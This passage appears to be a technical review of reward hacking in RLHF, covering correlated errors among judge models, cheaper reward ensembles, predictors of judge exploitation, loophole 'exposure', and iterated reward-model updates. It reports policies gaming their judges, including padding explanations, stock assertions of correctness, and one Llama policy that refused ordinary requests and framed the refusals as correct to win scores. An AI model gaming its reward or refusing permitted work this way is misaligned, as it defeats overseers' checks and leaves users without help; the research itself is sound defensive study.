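As a panel grows, its effective size approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had an effective size of 2.2, and adding more judges like them could not raise it above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

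All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors do more harm when a policy is trained against the panel than they do on random test questions, because training favors responses that fool all the judges at once.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a set of preference comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from different companies, the three had an effective size of only 1.4, meaning they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared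 with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, so a more independent panel can be less accurate.

Two fine-tuned Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the ensemble's effective size by only 0.11.

### When disagreement signals poor quality

The penalized mean assumes that responses on which the models disagree tend to be bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this while developing Adv-RM, using two reward models with different random seeds and a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the untrained policy and −0.70 on adversarial responses. The target model gave both sets similar scores, so its scores alone would not have distinguished them.

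A penalty on disagreement therefore adds mostly noise while a policy writes ordinary responses, and becomes informative once the policy finds responses that fool only one of the models. The −0.70 is probably larger in magnitude than it would be in ordinary training, because the attacker was rewarded for responses that the second model scored low. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements are useful for finding adversarial examples but that penalizing disagreement throughout training is not ideal.

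Low disagreement is weak evidence of safety. If all models are on the same scale and their errors have equal variance, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

Suppose each reward model's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and measure disagreement as the expected variance of the models' scores around the ensemble mean. Disagreement and the variance of the averaged error then add up to $\sigma^2$. With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, uncorrelated errors produce a disagreement of 0.8 and an averaged error with a variance of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance of the averaged error rises to 0.92, so the ensemble whose models agree more is much less accurate.

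No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better and every model were accurate. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality, such as human labels or known answers. If that measure is noisy, its errors look like errors shared by the models. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, but the errors of two similar language models are unlikely to be.

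### Cheaper ensembles

Running five full reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. Most ensembles that use less do so by making their members more alike.

| Version | What differs between members | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | All weights | Nothing, but it costs the most |
| Separate fine-tuning | Changes made during fine-tuning | Differences from pretraining |
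| Low-rank adapters | A small correction to shared weights | Most of the freedom to learn different features |
| Shared backbone | The final layer | All differences in how members represent a response |
| Weight averaging or merged experts | Nothing, once merged | Disagreement, and any rule that uses it |

With a shared backbone, one network computes a representation of the response and several small final layers score it. If a hack and a good answer have the same representation, each final layer must give both the same score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that taking the minimum of three such scores gave about the same gold reward as three full models. Both ensembles used the same starting model, so sharing a backbone did not lose any diversity from pretraining.

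Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave a model's weights frozen and add a trained correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), policies trained on the mean reward from an ensemble of reward models built with these adapters still overoptimized on summarization. Penalizing disagreement among the reward models eliminated the overoptimization, although the proxy reward ended lower.

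Weight averaging combines several fine-tuned reward models into one network. Liu and colleagues describe how WARM, a 2024 method, does this to smooth out the errors peculiar to each model. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average score for a linear final layer, but only approximates it for a whole network. The merged model also returns a single score, so a developer can no longer take the minimum of the individual models' scores or measure how much they disagree.

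Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety of an ensemble into one model. They copy certain layers of a language model eight times, train the copies as experts that handle different inputs, and average them into an ordinary reward model. One expert is always active and has 75% of the weight in the merge, which limits how much the other seven can contribute. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions with four or six other experts active at a time generally produced higher gold rewards than WARM and ensembles of four models, but their gold rewards still fell after peaking. With six active experts, the merged model reached a higher peak than the unmerged one and then declined, while the unmerged model's gold reward generally kept rising.

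## Which properties of language-model judges predict exploitation

Judges tend to share errors, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for choosing good ones. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed test. Several studies from 2026 trained policies against judges that differed in some measurable way and recorded which judges the policies exploited. Most of these studies used small policies and narrow tasks, such as grade-school mathematics.

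### Judges that reason before scoring

Some judges give a score immediately, while others first write out their reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds using a version of the gold-reward experiment. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general chat instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

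Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. With a larger judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but the policy still hacked the reward. Adding a KL penalty to training with the largest judge didn't prevent this at any of the four strengths tested.

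Gold scores kept rising with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But one Llama policy had learned to exploit the gold judge too. It refused ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal as correct. All 100 of its responses that the researchers inspected did this, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy didn't help.

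The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two responses, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

The rising gold scores are therefore poor evidence that reasoning judges resist exploitation. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but the later jump came at least partly from errors that the training judge shared with the gold judge. Reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, so those trained with it may also have learned the gold judge's weaknesses.

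Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test didn't predict the outcome. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
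| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose, partly through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose, partly through deception |

A judge's resistance to exploitation may depend more on what it reasons about than on whether it reasons. Zhou tested a judge that commits to its own answer to a math problem before it sees the policy's. When this judge supplied the reward, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) stayed at zero throughout training. Asking a judge to recompute the answer while it could see the policy's solution did not prevent hacking. Answering first only suits problems that the judge can solve and that have answers it can compare.

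### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

One explanation for judge hacking is that the judge isn't capable enough relative to the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied a judge weaker than its policy, using larger models than most such work. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. Hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge.

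The same judge took longer to exploit when it had more information. In a second set-up, the policy also learned to write short critiques of its own solutions, and the judge read both. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for many more steps. When the reward came from the correct answers instead, the peak was 77.3%. But without a word limit, the critic also hacked the judge, winning almost every time by writing longer critiques.

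Making a judge weaker lowers its ability and also shrinks its lead over the policy, so an experiment that only weakens the judge can't separate the two. Wang designed 42 training runs, covering 12 pairings of policy and judge, to tell them apart. The measure of ability was the *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead was

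$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Before most of the runs, Wang chose two comparisons in which the pairing with the weaker judge had the larger gap. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the answers of a policy that solved 33% of problems, for a gap of $1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40$. A 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.873 with a policy that solved 61%, for a gap of 1.49. The policy moved the smaller judge halfway from its initial false-positive rate to accepting every wrong answer in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. If the gap determined how fast a judge was exploited, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long. In the other comparison, the pairing with the larger gap was also exploited faster, taking 19 steps at a gap of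 1.76 compared with 37 steps at a gap of 0.99.

The table shows how seven judges fared against the smaller policy. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | In steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
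| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit. Size predicted exploitation poorly across families, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers.

Over all 12 pairings, AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how far the policy eventually fooled the judge. The gap's correlation was −0.30, with a confidence interval that included zero. However, 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ, and neither measure reliably predicted how soon hacking began. Wang also tried one judge smaller than its policy, but that judge solved problems about as well as the policy and came from a different model family. Both it and the judge Wang compared it with ended up almost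 completely fooled, so the result provides little evidence about the gap.

Wang then looked for a better predictor than AUC, using a written rule to choose among eight candidates by how well they fitted the first eight pairings. The choice was the calibration slope, which measures how strongly a rise in the judge's score predicts that an answer is correct. The slope's rank correlation with how far policies fooled the judges was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC, but Wang already knew those results when drawing up the candidates. To prevent later changes, Wang recorded a cryptographic hash of the choice and its fitted predictions, then tested them in 12 new runs with three other judges.

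The slope ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three. On average, the slope's predictions were off by 0.19 and AUC's by 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no change in the judge's false-positive rate and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. A random guess would rank three judges perfectly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive, but it gave no reason to prefer the slope.

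Zhou points out that a judge's pass rate can exceed a policy's true accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. Zhou's policy was right 20% of the time but reached a pass rate of 94%, a gap of 74 percentage points out of a possible 80. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most 5 points, though this limit rises if the policy becomes less accurate.

### Exposure to known loopholes

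AUC averages over all of a policy's wrong answers, so it can't show which error a policy will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They used judges that compare a policy's answer to a math problem with the correct one. Such judges can still be unreliable, and a policy collapsed against one in the earlier experiments on gradient penalties. The study covers 14 known patterns that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept, including the stock openings that Master-RM learned to reject.

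The prediction assumes that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Suppose each training step uses $N$ responses, a share $p$ of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability $f$. The pattern's *exposure* is

$$E = N\,p\,f,$$

the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern in a step, measured at the start of training.

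In one run with 256 responses per step, two patterns were bare assertions that the answer was correct. The policy produced the first in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of accepted responses per step, was $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$. The second appeared in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. By exposure, the first pattern was the likelier exploit, even though the second had the higher false-positive rate.

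Exposure also gives an estimate of when exploitation will begin. From earlier runs, the researchers had fitted the formula

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}}$$

for the step $t$ at which the policy starts to exploit a pattern. For the first pattern it gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. The policy began exploiting that pattern at step 60 and never exploited the second.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern with an exposure under 1.92 took hold in the main runs. In three control runs, a policy with no added patterns trained for 300 steps against the judge most vulnerable to them and exploited none. For the other runs, the researchers therefore mixed the patterns into the policy's fine-tuning data at chosen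 rates, which made them far more common than they would normally be.

The researchers recorded the exposures before training. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. In another four runs, they used a rule to block one pattern, as a developer might when fixing a known flaw. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first.

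| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two added patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In all nine later runs where exposure correctly predicted the pattern, exploitation also began within the predicted range of steps. Blocking the first pattern a policy had exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

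High exposure wasn't enough on easy problems, where patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The reason lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts an average response with probability $q$, a pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

On hard problems, vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses early in training, so a pattern with a 61% chance of acceptance had an average advantage of about $0.40/0.41 \approx 1$. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which makes the same pattern slightly worse than an average response. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

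Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the other pattern later replaced the first, although its initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once most responses follow the first pattern, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often has a positive advantage. A developer who ranks flaws by exposure may therefore underrate the one that dominates at the end.

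The 14 patterns are also much cruder than the errors in Wang's runs, where hacking arose without added patterns. Of 220 wrong answers that fooled the judges in those runs, 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. Almost all were fluent and confident. Treating wrong answers as a single pattern shows why hacking began so soon. The smaller policy got about 76% of its training responses wrong at first, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27% of wrong answers. With 64 responses per step, the exposure was about 13 accepted wrong answers per step.

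### Verifiers that score too high or too low

Exposure counts only false acceptances. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. To have a true reward that a program could calculate exactly, they used access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The policy explains a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, a program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision.

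The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. Suppose three features settle a decision and the policy cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true reward is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac38 \times 1}{\tfrac38 + 1} \approx 0.55.$$

An explanation that cites only two of the three features gets a score of 0.8. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the padded explanation the maximum score and ranks it above the incomplete one.

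The researchers call a verifier *optimistic* if it overstates the true reward on average, and *pessimistic* if it understates it. They also measured its *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Against each verifier, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two final values for a setting, they come from two runs.

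| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
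| Treats some similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall verifiers by padding its explanations. When the verifier checked only the decision, the policy learned almost nothing, because nearly every response stated the right decision and all the advantages were zero in 137 of 150 steps. The verifier with a missing rule substantially understated the true reward but usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm.

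Pessimistic errors were sometimes harmful. A verifier that misread 30% of features did about as much damage as the sufficiency check, though its selection error was also higher. After adjusting for selection error and for steps where the policy learned nothing, Arunkumar and colleagues found that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. This fits the earlier argument that training amplifies overrated responses but not underrated ones.

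The direction of this result replicated more reliably than its size. With new training software and two families of models, the sufficiency check lowered the true reward in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller. The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic damage was 3.2, but its confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

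The harmless language-model judge is encouraging but limited evidence, because it was used in a single run and had a much narrower job than deciding whether an essay is good. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, while a program calculated the score.

The pattern of a checker's false acceptances can matter more than their rate. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training collapsed when the checker's false acceptances were lopsided around the right answer, but only stalled when they were symmetric, even though the symmetric checker had a higher error rate.

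### What to measure before training

The most useful measurement is the judge's false-positive rate on the kinds of wrong output the policy is likely to produce. A developer can sample the starting policy on its training prompts, find the wrong responses with a trusted check, sort them by type of error, and calculate how often each type occurs and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number generated in one of their training runs.

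A judge that agrees more often with people, or with correct answers, can still be exploited more often. Two of the study's judges had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones) of 97.9% and 93.3% on the policy's ordinary answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, but those patterns were too rare in ordinary answers to affect its accuracy.

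This audit can miss an exploit that is rare at the start. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 rewarded responses per step when each step samples 256. At that rate, a run would take about 1,200 steps to collect 234 rewarded responses, the fewest that preceded exploitation in any of the main runs. Those runs lasted only 300 steps, but training in the reasoning-judge study lasted up to 1,200, and gold scores began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit on later versions of the policy.

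Apart from the Gemini experiment, the trained policies in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and the exposure predictions come from a single policy with 1.5 billion. A stronger policy may find errors that nobody has listed. Most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. For advice or creative writing, calculating a false-positive rate requires first deciding which responses are bad. The gold judge that the Llama policy fooled, gpt-oss-120b, would have labeled many of that policy's refusals as good.

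## Updating the overseer while the policy trains

Because the policy keeps changing, a frozen overseer spends most of a training run scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. Adv-RM and the prover-verifier game retrain the overseer on an attacker's outputs. Developers can also retrain it on the policy's latest outputs with fresh human labels, which is called *iterated RLHF*. If this works well enough, an overseer may not need to resist strong optimization, because each version would be replaced before the policy had optimized against it much.

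### The vulnerable-helper argument

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argued that most plans for aligning an AI system rely on helper models to train or check it. These plans will fail if the main system can exploit the helpers, which FAR.AI expected it could. To its knowledge, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo lost 97% of its games to an adversarial policy trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

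FAR.AI rated several approaches by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper. It describes the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
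| Amplifying an imitation-trained model with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ranking mostly reflects how strongly training rewards a model for fooling the helper. In reinforcement learning, fooling the helper raises the reward that training maximizes. Training a model to imitate demonstrations creates no such incentive. Auditing tools supply no reward either, but developers create some pressure to fool them if they use the results to stop or adjust training runs.

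One reply in the discussion of the post is that a reward model only has to rank the current policy's outputs well enough until the next batch of human labels arrives, rather than withstand unlimited optimization. If the policy exploits an error, the error appears in the outputs that people compare, and their choices correct the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model just needs more labels, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

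There are two objections to this reply. First, the policy may find errors faster than people can correct them. If every error needs its own correction, the number of labels needed could become impractical, and explicit adversarial training has not made models robust either. Second, the reply assumes that people can recognize a bad output, but the policy may learn to trick them, and some outputs are hard for anyone to judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another when they rated language-model responses, even with a shared rubric.

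### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the first part with a version of the gold-reward experiment. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled comparisons for 1,000 prompts, using responses from the latest policy. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They varied three things:

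- **Data:** the reward model learned from the newest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from a fixed-size sample of them.
- **Reward:** the policy optimized the newest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the reward models so far, or one model with their averaged weights.
- **Starting policy:** each round began from the original policy, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights.

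In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and average gold scores became negative. When the reward model used all the data and the policy restarted each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Keeping all the data worked best, partly because the final reward model then had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Combining reward models added little when the proxies had 70 million parameters, although ensembles came close to the best method when they had 160 million.

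Updating the reward model did not always fix the policy. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness, which left the overoptimized policies' outputs too similar for further training to improve them. Starting from weights between the old and new ones helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

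This supports a safeguard proposed in the same discussion as the reply: train a policy, have people label its outputs, then return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected reward model. However, each restart also discards what the policy had learned correctly.

### When fresh comparisons teach too little

Fresh comparisons can also become uninformative. When 96% of a policy's responses use the flawed style from earlier examples, about 8% of new pairs compare that style with something else. At 99.9%, only about 2 pairs in 1,000 do, and the rest provide no evidence about whether the style itself is bad.

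*Alignment Tampering* (2026) found a related effect of repeatedly retraining a reward model on outputs from a policy that almost always showed a bias. Most new preference pairs contained two biased responses, which diluted the older pairs in which only the chosen response was biased. Later rounds amplified the bias less, but they also improved the policy's win rate less.

The reward model must also be able to represent the reward its labels reflect. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next, but ordinary training ignores this influence. In a simulation with a known true reward, the policy first moved toward the best output and then drifted away, even though the reward model was constantly retrained on correct values. This was especially likely when the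 reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

Their remedy changes the policy's objective. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of

$$r_t(x,y) - r_{t-1}(x,y)$$

to the reward, where $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the reward model's scores after and before its latest update. A response whose score has just fallen gets a further penalty, on the assumption that the reward model was overrating it and still is. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, a version of this correction for paired comparisons won 54.6% of untied comparisons against standard iterated RLHF. Nearly half of all the comparisons were ties. A version with direct access to the simulated labeler's preferences won 63.2%, so most of the possible gain depended on information that a developer wouldn't have.

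### How far a policy can go between labels

The reply implies a schedule. Suppose gold reward peaks when the policy reaches a KL divergence of $\kappa$ from the policy that wrote the last labeled data. The developer should then collect new labels by that point. To reach a total divergence of $K$ from the original policy, the number of rounds $n$ lies roughly in the range

$$\sqrt{K/\kappa} \;\le\; n \;\le\; K/\kappa.$$

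The lower figure applies if every round moves the policy in the same direction, because the square roots of the rounds' KL divergences then add up. The upper figure applies if each round moves the policy in an unrelated direction, because the divergences themselves then add up. Both figures are exact for normal distributions with fixed spread but only approximate for language models.

In the first round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gold reward had collapsed by the time divergence reached about 200, so relabeling has to come earlier. Stopping at 100 leaves a margin, and a small unprotected policy in the SignCert-PO tests also peaked at about that divergence. Reaching a total divergence of 400 would then take two to four rounds, or 2,000 to 4,000 comparisons at 1,000 per round. If the safe divergence were 25, it would take 4 to 16 rounds.

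At a dollar or more per comparison, 4,000 labels are cheap next to a large training run, but waiting for them may delay the run considerably. If each comparison takes two minutes, 1,000 of them take 33 hours of work, and the policy should not train against the old reward model in the meantime.

A safe distance measured on one task can be badly wrong for another. The legal reasoning model described earlier lost a third of its accuracy while its logged KL divergence was below 0.01. If the safe distance were 0.01, the policy would need between 10 and 100 rounds to reach a divergence of just 1. A developer therefore needs to measure the gold-reward curve for each task, and again whenever the policy or reward model changes.

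Production data also suggest that reward models can go out of date quickly. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat system improved over many rounds, reward models correctly predicted only about 55–60% of preferences in later batches of ordinary comparisons, and 50–55%, close to chance, for comparisons made during live conversations. Accuracy on a batch rose once the reward model had trained on it. Some of the difference may come from changes in what people wanted rather than in the policy.

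More frequent updates can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 preference labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one whose reward model had learned from 200,000 labels collected before training. Part of the gain came from requesting labels for the pairs that the reward model was least certain how to rank. A Gemini-based reward model simulated the human labels and also judged the final policies, so the experiment supports the claim that labels can keep pace with a changing policy but can't show whether the policy would fool people.

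### Updates without people

Automatic updates avoid the wait for human labels. In the math experiments in *Cooper* (2025), accuracy with a frozen reward model fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward rose nearly to its maximum. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed around 0.5.

Baldo and colleagues worked on clinical counseling and creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one penalty at a time, and a smaller judge then checked every response for all the active penalties. The reward became

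$$r(x,y) - 0.5\,m(x,y),$$

where $m$ is the number of penalties that the response triggered.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, almost all of the final policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties greatly reduced the decline in quality but didn't eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, but this did not prevent hacking. That result supports the counter-reply's claim that correcting known errors is not enough, although the penalties show that frequent corrections can delay the damage. The penalties rely on a language model to detect errors,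 so they don't help with those it can't detect.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without any new labels. They give more weight to old comparisons that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ wrote the original responses, the weight of a pair is

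$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}.$$

With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits human preferences on the current policy's outputs. In the flawed-style example, about 20 of the 10,000 original pairs would compare the style with an ordinary answer. After the style's frequency rises from 0.1% to 96%, each of those pairs gets a weight of about 38, while a pair of ordinary answers gets about 0.002. The reward model would then learn almost entirely from the 20 pairs that could correct its error. But 20 noisy labels are not much evidence, and if the original policy had never written the style, there would be no such pairs to weight.

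The researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. In the example, the 20 informative pairs then have only 1% more weight than the others.

The full method nevertheless produced better policies. On summarization, it raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 80.5% to 89.6%. However, the method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, as in the reference resets described earlier. In a separate set of single runs, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with only the reference moved, and 71.7% with the full method, so about two thirds of the gain came without reweighting.

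### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states along with the response. A small attention module extracts useful information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. The weight on the policy's hidden states grows during training.

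After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to rank the highest-scoring response to each prompt above the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. R2M changes only the attention module and the final scoring layer, so the updates take little compute.

The table compares R2M with simpler versions, all using RLOO, a score-only algorithm. The chat results are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and the summarization results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

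| Reward model | Chat | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

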